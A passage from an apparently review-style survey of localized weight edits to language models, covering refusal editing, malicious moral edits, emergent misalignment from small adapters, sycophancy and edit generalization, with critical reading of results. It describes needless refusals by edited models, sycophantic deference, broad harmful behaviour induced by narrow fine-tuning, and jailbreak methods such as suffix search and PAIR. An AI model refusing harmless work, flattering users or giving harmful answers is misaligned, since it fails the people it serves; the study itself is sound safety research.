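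The column d limits the edit's effect on the output to the refusal direction. The row k determines which inputs trigger the change, and Sun and colleagues choose it to make the edit strongest where the component already writes most strongly along d. Substituting k into the formula gives the amplification rule again, with α replaced by λ / ‖Wᵀd‖. Steer2Edit therefore amplifies components that push toward refusal and weakens those that push against it. It needs no training, but the developer still has to search for good settings, which takes minutes per model.

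Sun and colleagues tested the edited models on harmful requests from AdvBench, disguised with two automated attacks. They report the share of requests that the models refused, so higher is safer. The ability score is the average accuracy on commonsense, programming and mathematics questions. For each model, the table includes a run-time steering result with a similar ability score.

| Model | Method | Attacks refused (%) | Ability (%) |
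|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | none | 49.9 | 35.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | steering of 100 selected units | 77.2 | 30.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Steer2Edit | 88.2 | 28.0 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | none | 66.6 | 51.8 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | steering | 79.4 | 37.9 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | Steer2Edit | 97.0 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | none | 73.9 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | steering | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Steer2Edit | 98.2 | 76.0 |

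Qwen lost almost no ability, but the Llama models lost a lot. The 70B model's accuracy in mathematics fell from 48.3 to 26.9 percent. Sun and colleagues ranked settings by safety, so a developer could probably find a milder edit. With weaker steering, for instance, the 70B model refused 78.9 percent of the attacks and kept an ability score of 48.1 percent.

The edit compares better with steering when needless refusals are considered. It raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate on borderline but harmless prompts from 60.1 to 66.4 percent. Steering with a similar rate of needless refusals (65.8 percent) stopped only 60.5 percent of the attacks.

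Most of the safety edits went to a few attention heads in later layers, and editing heads alone worked much better than editing neurons alone. In transplants by Zong and colleagues, feed-forward matrices transferred far more refusals than attention matrices. Both results may hold despite the apparent conflict, because amplifying a head can strengthen refusals even if safety training never changed it.

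For truthfulness, the direction is the difference between a model's truthful and false answers, as labeled by another model. TruthfulQA tests whether the model assigns a higher probability to a true answer than to a plausible false one. Llama-3-8B's score on this test rose from 40.3 to 53.1 percent, while its ability score fell from 65.8 to 62.7 percent. When Sun and colleagues had a different model label the answers, the truthfulness score was 50.6 percent and the ability score didn't fall.

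These gains are hard to interpret because a badly damaged model can score even higher on the same test. When Sun and colleagues removed the part of the method that leaves weakly scored components unchanged, Llama-3-8B's ability score dropped to zero, but it scored 57.95 percent on TruthfulQA, higher than with the working edit.

### Directions in weights

Directions can also be computed from a model's weights. *Editing models with task arithmetic* subtracts a pre-trained model's weights from those of the same model after fine-tuning on a task. Adding the difference to a model improves its performance on that task. Wang, Zhou and colleagues apply a similar idea to writing style in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, using the difference between models trained on contrasting styles.

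Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger's contrastive weight steering does this for behavior. A developer trains one copy of the model toward a behavior (θ⁺) and another toward its opposite (θ⁻), then adds the scaled difference to the original weights θ₀:

θ′ = θ₀ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

Subtracting is meant to cancel whatever both copies learned, such as the format of the training examples. Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 and ends at 0.56 in the refusing copy and 0.52 in the complying copy. The difference is 0.04, so with α = 2 the edited weight is 0.50 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.58. Another weight that moves from 0.30 to 0.33 in both copies stays at 0.30 in the edited model.

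Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, also tested what happens without the subtraction. They trained Gemma-3-4B only to refuse requests for help with crimes, and it then refused 57.0 percent of harmless prompts. With contrastive weight steering at a strength of 1, the model refused 2.2 percent of harmless prompts and 83.6 percent of harmful ones. The comparison somewhat favors subtraction, because they used the refusal-only copy at full strength and could have scaled down its weight change too.

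### C-ΔΘ: subtracting inside a circuit

Contrastive weight steering can change weights throughout the model. Kasliwal and colleagues' own method, C-ΔΘ, confines the change to a circuit:

1. **Find the circuit.** The model reads each harmful prompt twice, followed once by the opening of a refusal and once by the opening of a compliant answer. EAP-IG, the gradient-based approximation described earlier, scores each output of the down matrices by its effect on the difference in the model's predictions. The top 15 or 20 percent form the circuit, which holds less than 5 percent of the model's weights.
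2. **Train a copy to refuse.** The training data pair harmful prompts with refusal phrases, and a mask blocks changes outside the circuit.
3. **Train a copy to comply.** It uses the same prompts and the same mask, and serves only as the comparison for the subtraction.
4. **Subtract, scale and add.** The difference between the copies is zero outside the circuit, so adding it to the original model changes only weights inside the circuit. The developer picks α by trying several values, with no further training.

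The researchers made a separate edit for each of five categories of harm and tested it on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table shows results for four of the categories on two models. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused. The "no mask" edit applies contrastive weight steering to the down matrices without a circuit, and the "lowest-scored" edit uses the outputs that EAP-IG ranked last.

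| Model | Category | Unedited | No mask | Lowest-scored | C-ΔΘ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | crime | 42.2 / 1.2 | 86.0 / 15.4 | 65.0 / 1.2 | 83.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | sexual content | 8.4 / 1.2 | 63.6 / 3.8 | 46.2 / 1.8 | 63.8 / 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | health advice | 12.2 / 1.2 | 49.2 / 13.8 | 19.0 / 0.8 | 51.4 / 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | legal advice | 4.4 / 1.2 | 46.8 / 7.6 | 18.8 / 1.6 | 42.6 / 6.2 |
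| Gemma-3-4B | crime | 34.8 / 0.4 | 83.0 / 3.0 | 79.8 / 2.8 | 90.8 / 2.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | sexual content | 8.0 / 0.4 | 75.0 / 3.4 | 70.6 / 3.2 | 74.2 / 3.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | health advice | 4.6 / 0.4 | 52.4 / 12.4 | 62.6 / 26.4 | 52.2 / 9.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | legal advice | 1.0 / 0.4 | 34.0 / 6.4 | 27.2 / 8.2 | 36.8 / 11.2 |

The circuit helped most with crime prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, where it cut needless refusals from 15.4 to 2.6 percent and barely changed refusals of harmful prompts. On Llama-3.2-3B, needless refusals of crime prompts fell from 18.4 to 10.8 percent. The three Gemma models improved by less than one percentage point on this measure. For sexual content on Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit nearly doubled needless refusals.

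The edits work much less well for health and legal advice. The six edited models refused 14.2 to 66.4 percent of the harmful health prompts and 26.0 to 65.0 percent of the harmful legal ones, so most still answered a large share. Kasliwal and colleagues suggest that the models represent the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable advice less clearly in these areas. Raising the edit strength would produce more refusals, but needless refusals are already fairly common. Gemma-2-9B refused 15.8 percent of harmless prompts after the legal edit.

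With ordinary run-time steering, Gemma-3-4B refused 90.2 percent of the harmful crime prompts, about as many as with C-ΔΘ, but also 68.0 percent of the harmless prompts. Conditional steering, which is applied only when a prompt looks harmful, roughly matched C-ΔΘ on crime prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, but it made Llama-3.2-1B refuse almost half of the harmless prompts.

### Does the circuit matter?

Kasliwal and colleagues attribute the gap between C-ΔΘ and the unmasked edit to the circuit, but the two edits also differ in how they were trained and how their strength was chosen. The unmasked edit used LoRA and 25 passes through its data, while C-ΔΘ trained the selected weights directly for 8 passes. The researchers chose C-ΔΘ's strength under a cap on needless refusals, but chose the unmasked edit's strength to match C-ΔΘ's refusals of harmful prompts, apparently without such a cap.

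Steering the whole model can also work better than it does in the paper's main comparison, which uses a strength of 1.5 for Gemma-3-4B. At that strength, the model refused 40.2 percent of harmless health prompts. At a strength of 1, it refused 47.2 percent of harmful health prompts and 4.2 percent of harmless ones, compared with 52.2 and 9.6 percent for C-ΔΘ. For sexual content, it refused more harmful prompts than C-ΔΘ (83.0 against 74.2 percent) and almost the same share of harmless ones.

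The test with the lowest-scored outputs is better controlled, because only the mask changes. Llama-3.1-8B refused about 20 percentage points more harmful prompts, averaged over the five categories, when C-ΔΘ edited the circuit than when it edited the lowest-scored outputs. On Gemma-3-4B the average difference was less than 4 points, so editing even the outputs that the search ranked last could produce most of the refusals. Both masks used the same strength, and on Llama the lowest-scored outputs never caused more needless refusals than the circuit did, so a higher strength for those outputs might have closed some of the gap.

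The C-ΔΘ paper lists no ablation that uses a random circuit, so some of the method's selectivity could come just from changing fewer weights. In *SafeEvo*, a random mask limited needless refusals about as well as a targeted one.

The circuits for different categories also overlap a lot. On Llama-3.1-8B, the intersection over union between two categories averaged 0.57, compared with about 0.11 for random selections of the same size. Kasliwal and colleagues see this as evidence of a shared refusal mechanism. But the search uses the same refusal and compliance phrases for every category, so some of the overlap may come from those phrases.

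A developer can cover several categories by merging the edit for each into one model. In Gemma-3-4B, merging the edits for sexual content and health advice lowered needless refusals from about 6 percent for either edit alone to 1.6 percent. Refusals of harmful prompts also fell, from 88.2 to 82.2 percent for sexual content and from 53.0 to 39.6 percent for health advice. Kasliwal and colleagues describe the drop in needless refusals as better selectivity, but the merged edit may simply be weaker.

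## Editing moral judgments, sycophancy and other dispositions

Refusals are relatively easy to edit because much the same answer suits every harmful request, whereas honesty and fairness call for different answers in different situations. A fact edit links one subject to one new answer. Editing a value this way means splitting it into many such pairs and hoping that changing a few of them changes the rest correctly.

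### Turning a moral scenario into a fact

Researchers who edit facts usually write each one as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle". Huang and colleagues apply this scheme to ethics and call the result Behavior Editing. In one version, the subject is a situation and the object is what the model would do in it. A model asked what it would do as a security guard who sees someone shoplifting might answer that it would stop the shoplifter and contact the authorities. A malicious edit changes that answer to blackmailing the shoplifter. In the other version, the subject is an action and the object is a moral judgment of it, so an edit might change "wrong" to "acceptable".

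ROME requires a short phrase as its subject, so GPT-4.1 condenses each behavior scenario into such a phrase. For example, a description of a student talking with teammates about who did what becomes "discussing group project contributions". GPT-4.1 then writes a question about how the model would behave in that situation, using the phrase word for word. Condensing the scenario removes details that may matter morally.

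The benchmark, BehaviorBench, has 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets. Half come from five parts of ETHICS, a collection of short cases about justice, duty, virtue and everyday morality. The rest are 200 scenes from text adventure games, 100 everyday social norms and 201 dilemmas from MoralChoice, each with two possible actions. About half of these dilemmas are deliberately ambiguous.

Huang and colleagues tested three main methods on nine open-weight models. ROME and FT-M (fine-tuning with masking) change weights, while in-context editing puts the desired answer in the prompt. FT-M trains only selected layers, and "masking" means that the prompt is excluded from the training loss. ROME and FT-M usually produced the intended answer in the edited scenario, whether the edit was benevolent or malicious. In-context editing was less consistent. The paper reports these results in bar charts without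 exact figures. Judgments about justice and virtue were the easiest to change, and those about duty were the hardest.

This much resembles fact editing. An editor can replace a model's answer to one moral question in either direction.

### One edit, many changed answers

Huang and colleagues also tested how single edits affect a model's answers on other scenarios. They measured moral accuracy, the share of answers that match the dataset's labels. They report that one edit can shift moral accuracy across many scenarios, and that ROME and FT-M shift it more than in-context editing does. They describe this as a change in the model's "global moral alignment" that people with good or bad intentions could make.

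The experiments provide much stronger evidence that one bad example can lower moral accuracy in other scenarios than that one good example can raise it. The main charts of moral accuracy across scenarios all show malicious edits, while benevolent edits appear in charts of success on the targeted behavior.

The shift also violates locality, since the paper's objective allows no change outside the edited scenario. This may suit an attacker, but not a developer who wanted to correct one judgment.

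An edit to a model's values could reasonably change its behavior in related scenarios. If an edit makes a model take credit for its teammates' work, we might expect it to exaggerate in a job application too. But there is no good reason for the same edit to change its answer about euthanasia. Moral accuracy does not distinguish between these changes. To separate them, researchers would have to decide before the edit which answers should change.

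Poor locality is common in fact editing. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found locality unsatisfactory for every method they tested except FT-M and in-context editing. ROME's broad effect is therefore unsurprising, but FT-M's is more interesting because that method was better at leaving unrelated facts alone. Moral judgments may be more closely connected than facts, or the test questions may share a small set of possible answers.

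### A preference for one label

The second explanation needs ruling out. Suppose a model judges 50 acceptable and 50 wrong actions and gets 45 of each right, or 90 percent accuracy. An edit then teaches it that one particular theft is acceptable. If the edit just makes the word "acceptable" more likely everywhere, the model may call all 100 actions acceptable. Its accuracy would drop to 50 percent because it would misjudge all the wrong actions. This would look like a collapse in moral judgment, even though the edit had only made the model more likely to answer "acceptable".

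BehaviorBench is vulnerable to this problem because its datasets have balanced labels, so a model that always gives the same answer scores about 50 percent. In this example, a model whose values had really reversed would score near 10 percent. A constant answer could therefore explain a fall toward 50 percent, but it could not easily explain accuracy well below that.

Results from fact editing give some reason to expect such a bias. In Ye and colleagues' MEMIT experiments, edited models often gave the newly inserted answer to a different question about the same subject. Edited moral verdicts could spread to other questions even more easily, because hundreds of test questions have the same format and the same two answers. The MoralChoice tests of broad accuracy on open-weight models also seem to use the version with options A and B, where a preference for one letter would have the same effect.

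Huang and colleagues' charts show only overall accuracy, so the shift could come from label bias or from a general turn toward bad judgment. Reporting accuracy separately for each label would help distinguish the two. Researchers could also compare two malicious edits with opposite labels, one teaching the model that a theft is acceptable and the other that a kind act is wrong. If the shift comes from label bias, the first edit should cause errors mainly on wrong actions and the second mainly on acceptable ones. A general turn toward bad judgment should cause both kinds of error after either edit.

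Moral accuracy is also harder to judge in ambiguous scenarios. In one, a family asks a doctor to end the life of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak, and the dataset labels refusing as the good action. A model that switches to the other answer has changed its position on a contested question, but it has not clearly become less accurate.

### Broad misbehavior from small adapters

Emergent misalignment is a broad shift that shows up in free-text answers, so label bias can't explain it. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models to write code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions, and the effect was most noticeable in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on insecure code that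 the prompts presented as educational, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter.

Later in 2025, Turner and colleagues produced the effect with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, whose update has the same form as ROME's. For one down-projection matrix of Qwen2.5-14B, such an adapter has about 19,000 trainable parameters, compared with more than 14 billion parameters in the full model. The training data contained bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports.

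Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, repeated the training on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. They trained rank-32 adapters on all attention and feed-forward matrices, adding trainable parameters equal to about 2 percent of the model's total. The three resulting models answered 168 prompts on other topics, eight times each. Another model rated the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence.

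Haseeb and Tahir then looked for the attention heads responsible by selecting, in each model, the five that moved its activations most strongly toward the pattern of misaligned answers. As each model generated its answers, they replaced those heads' outputs with what the original model would have computed from the same text. The last three columns of the table show the results for nine prompts.

| Training topic | Misaligned, 168 prompts (%) | Misaligned, nine prompts (%) | Five selected heads reverted (%) | Five random heads reverted (%) |
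|---|---|---|---|---|
| medical advice | 26.8 | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| financial advice | 34.5 | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| extreme sports | 27.3 | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

Three of the five heads were the same in all three models, and the answers did not become less coherent. The test used only nine prompts, and the replacement happened at run time, so it is not yet a weight edit. Still, the result gives developers a starting point, and the random heads are a good control.

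Why does narrow training have such broad effects? Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, showed that a model can learn to give bad medical advice and behave normally otherwise, but only with an extra term in the loss:

loss = loss on the bad advice + λ × change in the model's predictions on other topics

Without this term, training produced general misalignment, which fit the training data better than narrow misalignment and was more robust to perturbations of the weights. A general tendency to give harmful answers is apparently easier to learn than one limited to medicine.

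This is evidence against the idea that changing few weights keeps an edit narrow. Even a rank-1 change can affect answers on almost any topic, and the narrow version stayed narrow because training explicitly penalized changes in behavior on other topics. The layer also matters. In a comment on the accompanying forum post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, one of the researchers reported that single-layer adapters worked best in the central layers of a 48-layer model. At layers 29 to 31 they sometimes produced the narrow version, but not much bad advice, and above layer 31 rank-1 adapters stopped working.

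Other follow-ups show that the effect is less uniform than the first results implied. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it in Qwen2.5-14B with both rank-1 and rank-32 adapters. Training on 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to realign the model, and further bad advice no longer affected it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched their lengths, the quick realignment largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

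The models gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but their responses to StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, stayed mostly the same. Refusals and this broader disposition can therefore change separately, so a low attack success rate doesn't show that a model is well aligned in general.

Very small adapters don't always suffice. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, misalignment was low with the smallest-rank adapters and peaked at intermediate ranks.

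Researchers also disagree about whether different datasets produce the same misalignment inside the model. Earlier work found that the activation directions from different datasets were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) concludes that, for its own datasets, each domain has its own direction and there is no single "evilness" vector. If so, an edit that removes misalignment caused by medical data might not remove misalignment from another source.

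Emergent misalignment makes the broad shift in Behavior Editing more believable, but Haseeb and Tahir's medical model was trained on more than 6,000 examples, whereas Behavior Editing changes one scenario. Thousands of examples of bad advice have little in common except that they are harmful, which pushes the model toward a general rule. A single example fits many rules, including "answer B".

### Sycophancy

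Sycophancy is a model's tendency to defer to users even when they are wrong. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce it in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B by training about 3 percent of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks. A neuron here seems to mean one entry in the vector that enters and leaves the block, plus the weights that read from and write to that entry.

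To find these neurons, O'Brien and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained a linear probe on these features to predict whether an answer is sycophantic, then used the autoencoder's decoder to convert the probe's weights into one score per neuron. They ranked the neurons from all chosen layers together and selected those with the highest scores. For comparison, they also trained a probe directly on the activations.

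In the training examples, the model gives the correct answer even when the user suggests a wrong one. In one, the user says that an expert panel has identified the German group Die Brücke as Impressionists, then asks which movement the group belonged to. The target answer is still Expressionism. The loss also penalizes departures from the original model's predictions, and a mask blocks gradients for all neurons except those being edited.

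The table shows part of the results. The three question sets, on language research, philosophy and politics, measure how often the model prefers the answer that agrees with the user. Mirroring measures how far the user's opinion moves the model's position, and the delusion score measures how readily the model accepts delusional statements. Lower scores are meant to be better on every measure. The "48 heads" rows show an earlier method that trains only attention heads.

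| Model | Weights trained | Language research (%) | Philosophy (%) | Politics (%) | Mirroring | Delusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | none | 91.3 | 90.4 | 50.2 | 4.39 | 2.90 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 48 heads | 89.8 | 90.4 | 50.1 | 4.34 | 2.50 |
| Gemma-2-2B | neurons, direct probe | 50.3 | 54.0 | 86.4 | 2.35 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B | neurons, autoencoder | 50.0 | 50.2 | 79.6 | 2.68 | 3.30 |
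| Gemma-2-9B | none | 98.6 | 98.7 | 74.2 | 4.25 | 3.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48 heads | 98.7 | 99.3 | 74.0 | 3.64 | 2.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | neurons, direct probe | 79.9 | 69.6 | 92.2 | 1.51 | 2.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | neurons, autoencoder | 83.4 | 60.8 | 86.1 | 1.80 | 3.43 |

The smaller model's preference for agreeing with the user about politics rose from 50.2 to 79.6 percent, although O'Brien and colleagues count politics among the improvements. Its other two scores fell almost exactly to 50 percent, the rate expected from choosing randomly between two options. A model that had learned to judge questions on their merits should not agree more with users about politics. A change in how the model handles these answer formats would explain the pattern at least as well.

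The most encouraging result is that mirroring fell substantially in both models. However, the study did not test general ability, so the edits may have reduced mirroring by making the models less responsive to prompts in general. Neither model improved on a set of 53 open-ended questions, though the changes amount to only two or three questions. The study also has no control with random neurons, and the direct probe did about as well as the autoencoder, so it is unclear whether the careful search helped.

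Other studies place sycophancy elsewhere. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues found in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* that steering worked best in a small group of attention heads in the middle layers. In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël traced the behavior to the strongest component of one feed-forward matrix in ten of eleven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Shrinking that component reduced sycophancy steadily, and amplifying it made models sycophantic on neutral inputs.

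Noël's edit needs no training or examples, and in one small Gemma 4 model it both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning. Stronger edits damaged other abilities in more complicated ways. Being able to shift a behavior in both directions is much better causal evidence than a lower score after training. But the sycophancy test was again a forced choice, so it doesn't show whether the edited models are also less sycophantic in ordinary conversation.

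### Imitating one expert's judgment

A value can also be a professional standard, such as what makes a business idea promising. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama-3.1-8B score business proposals as particular experts would. Nine experts had rated proposals on six qualities, including technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers compared LoRA with AlphaEdit, which restricts edits to directions that barely affect the model's existing knowledge. With AlphaEdit, they inserted an expert's background and a few example scores as knowledge. The table shows the share of held-out scores that the model matched exactly.

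| Expert | Unedited (%) | Examples in prompt (%) | LoRA (%) | AlphaEdit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8 | 41.8 | 34.2 | 33.8 |
| B | 23.2 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 31.9 |
| C | 2.3 | 10.9 | 29.1 | 23.3 |
| D | 9.4 | 30.4 | 45.9 | 20.3 |
| E | 17.5 | 22.8 | 21.5 | 22.8 |
| F | 15.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 28.2 |
| G | 15.0 | 19.1 | 31.0 | 31.7 |
| H | 14.4 | 30.3 | 32.8 | 34.4 |
| I | 14.3 | 22.5 | 33.7 | 38.6 |

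AlphaEdit beat LoRA for five of the nine experts, by at most 4.9 percentage points, while LoRA beat AlphaEdit for the other four, by up to 25.6 points. Lin and colleagues conclude that editing is good for small adjustments but that fine-tuning is necessary when an expert is far from the base model.

The table as a whole doesn't support that account, although expert D fits it well. LoRA did better only for the two experts whom the unedited model matched most often (A and B) and the two it matched least often (C and D). AlphaEdit also made some of its largest gains with experts who started low, such as 21 points for C and 24 for I. It is safer to conclude that editing sometimes falls far short of fine-tuning, and that starting accuracy doesn't predict when.

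AlphaEdit's figures may also somewhat overstate its performance. They average 29.4 percent, but the best average for any fixed number of edits was 25.4 percent, so the table may use a different number of edits for each expert. The first edit raised the average from 16.1 to 21.7 percent, and results fluctuated after the sixth.

Much of the improvement could come from learning which scores an expert usually gives. On innovativeness, the unedited model matched the experts only 1.2 percent of the time, much less often than random guessing on a short scale would, so it must have favored scores the experts rarely used. Moving its typical score closer to theirs would improve the match even if it still couldn't tell a good proposal from a bad one. Lin and colleagues give no baseline that always predicts an expert's most common score. For expert B, LoRA and prompting had exactly the same accuracy,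 as they would if both gave every proposal the same score.

Adding an expert's stated criteria to the edit lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by up to 13.3 points. The experts had written these criteria after scoring the proposals, so the criteria may not describe how they actually decided. When the experts scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5 percent of their scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. Matching 30 or 40 percent of an expert's scores exactly might therefore be close to the best any method could do. A fairer test would check whether the model ranks proposals in the same order as the expert.

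### Which dispositions have been edited

The evidence that localized edits work is strongest for answers to single moral questions, which ROME and similar methods can replace much as they replace facts. Emergent misalignment results show that a small adapter can also change a broad disposition, across topics and in free text, but the changes were all for the worse. Noël's edits give reasonably good evidence that sycophancy in forced-choice questions depends on a small part of the weights.

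The evidence for the other dispositions is mostly changes in benchmark scores. Label bias could account for much of the broad moral shift in Behavior Editing. O'Brien and colleagues' neuron edits reduced some kinds of sycophancy but made another worse, and the expert edits may have taught the model little more than a typical score. None of these experiments shows that a localized edit can give a model a good value that it then applies sensibly in new situations. To show that, researchers would need a control edit to random weights and free-text answers to scenarios chosen in advance, including some where the edit should change the answer and some where it shouldn't.

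## Whether an edit carries over to new wordings, tasks and languages

An edit that works on its own training examples can carry over to new inputs in at least four ways. Suppose one edit makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, and another makes a model refuse requests for bomb instructions:

| Kind of transfer | Test of the fact edit | Test of the refusal edit |
|---|---|---|
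| paraphrase | ask which language Darrieux grew up speaking | ask for the instructions in other words |
| logical consequence | ask whether it's true that Darrieux's mother tongue is English | ask how to prevent bomb attacks, which should still get an answer |
| new task or attack | ask for a letter in Darrieux's mother tongue | hide the request in a story, or give the model tools |
| new language | ask in Thai | ask in Thai |

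An edit can pass one of these tests and fail the others.

### Paraphrases and realistic answers

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether corrections to models' actual mistakes carry over to reworded questions. They collected 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets, edited one wrong answer at a time, and then asked both the original question and a version reworded by GPT-4. They scored the answers in two ways.

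Editing research usually scores models using teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens before each prediction, even if the model would have written different ones. If the correct answer has four tokens, a model that gets only the first one wrong scores 75 percent, although on its own it would probably have given a wrong answer. The usual test also cuts the output to the length of the correct answer, which hides any errors after that point.

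In the realistic version, the prompt includes instructions, the model writes until it stops on its own, and a second model judges the answer. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Method | Original question, usual score (%) | Original question, realistic (%) | Paraphrase, usual score (%) | Paraphrase, realistic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 61.1 | 96.6 | 56.0 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 | 74.4 | 41.1 |
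| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 | 79.1 | 45.0 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 | 90.0 | 32.8 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 | 87.7 | 12.2 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 | 38.3 | 8.7 |

In realistic tests, the editing methods average 38.5 percent on the original questions, compared with about 96 percent in the usual tests. WISE and GRACE, which store new facts in added memory, lower the 38.5 percent average. Their models often gave the right answer but then kept writing and added errors. The four methods that change existing weights average 52.0 percent in the realistic tests.

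ROME's score on the original question fell by 37 percentage points under realistic scoring, and by another 17 when the question was reworded. So the larger problem was getting the model to produce the new answer unaided, even in the original wording. After 1,000 successive edits, average success fell to about 10 percent.

Most refusal tests avoid teacher forcing, because the edited model writes its own answer and a judge reads it. In that respect, their scores are more realistic than the usual scores for fact edits.

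### Negation and true-or-false questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested whether edited models follow the logical consequences of an edit. They made 2,000 edits with each of nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on four datasets and two models. After an edit such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English", they prompted the model with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that had learned the new fact should complete this with almost anything except "English".

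They also reversed the edit, teaching the model that Darrieux's mother language is *not* English and then testing it with "is". In a separate test, the model had to judge whether the inserted statement was true or false. The table gives results for two of the methods on Llama-3-8B.

| Dataset | Method | New answer after "is" (%) | New answer after "is not" (%) | Negated edit, new answer after "is" (%) | Statement judged true (%) |
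|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | MEMIT | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 | 64.6 |
| CounterFact | AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 73.1 | 83.0 | 76.5 |
| ZsRE | MEMIT | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 | 64.4 |
| ZsRE | AlphaEdit | 94.2 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 70.9 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | MEMIT | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 | 60.9 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | AlphaEdit | 65.4 | 4.2 | 36.2 | 65.8 |
| MQuAKE | MEMIT | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 | 32.8 |
| MQuAKE | AlphaEdit | 91.4 | 53.4 | 73.2 | 33.5 |

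On Wiki-CounterFact, the edited Llama models gave the new answer after "is not" only 4 to 8 percent of the time, so Liu and colleagues' conclusion that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets is too strong for that dataset. The new answer was still more probable than the old one in 76 to 81 percent of cases, although the sensible completion after the Darrieux edit, for example, would have been "is not French".

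They propose that the edit creates a shortcut from one token, "Darrieux", directly to "English", so the words in between hardly matter. The objective includes nothing to teach the model when *not* to say "English".

This is plausible given how these methods work. They take the key at the last token of the subject, and the model processes tokens from left to right, so its activations at "Darrieux" are the same whether "is" or "is not" comes next. The edit therefore inserts the same value either way, and only later computation can reflect the "not". ROME's protection for old knowledge doesn't help, because it covers other keys and the key is the same in both cases.

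The negation test lacks an important control, because Liu and colleagues don't report how the unedited models handle "is not". If the original Llama often completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", part of the failure comes from the model's general weakness with negation.

The true-or-false results are also hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B models edited with MEMIT called the new statement true in only 14 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. But the edit uses a plain sentence, while the test uses a chat prompt that tells the model to act as a strict fact-checker and answer in one word. Some of the drop may come from this change of format. The scoring also leaves out statements the model called true both before and after the edit, but keeps those that changed from true to false, which lowers the score a little. Accuracy didn't always drop. With AlphaEdit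 on Wiki-CounterFact, Llama judged the statement true about as often as it completed the sentence correctly.

### Whether refusal edits take the same shortcut

EVA is the refusal method most exposed to this problem, because it ties the token for a harmful word to a fixed refusal. The activation at "bomb" can reflect earlier words, such as "how do I defuse a", but not later ones, such as "disposal" in "bomb disposal". EVA penalizes changes on harmless inputs, but this helps only if those inputs include questions with the same harmful words.

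Neuron-selective training is less prone to this problem. Its loss applies to the answer, which comes after the whole request, so refusal can be trained to depend on any part of the request. Many versions also train on harmless requests paired with helpful answers, the kind of guidance that Liu and colleagues find missing from fact edits.

But a model can learn from harmless examples only the distinctions they contain, and the reasoning questions in NeST's training data differ from harmful requests in more than harmfulness. There is a real risk that a model trained on them will learn to refuse based on a cruder difference. XSTest is the closest thing to a negation test for refusals. Zhang and colleagues found few extra needless refusals on it after training selected neurons but many after training random ones, so this shortcut is not inevitable and may depend on which weights the method changes.

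### New attacks and new kinds of tasks

For refusal edits, the best-supported kind of transfer is to new attacks. NeST was trained on direct requests and also worked on disguised ones. After Zhao and colleagues trained Vicuna-13B on plain refusals, the success rate of an attack that searches for suffixes that make the model comply fell from 100 percent to zero. The success rate of PAIR, which uses a second model to rewrite the request repeatedly, fell from 89 percent to 9 percent.

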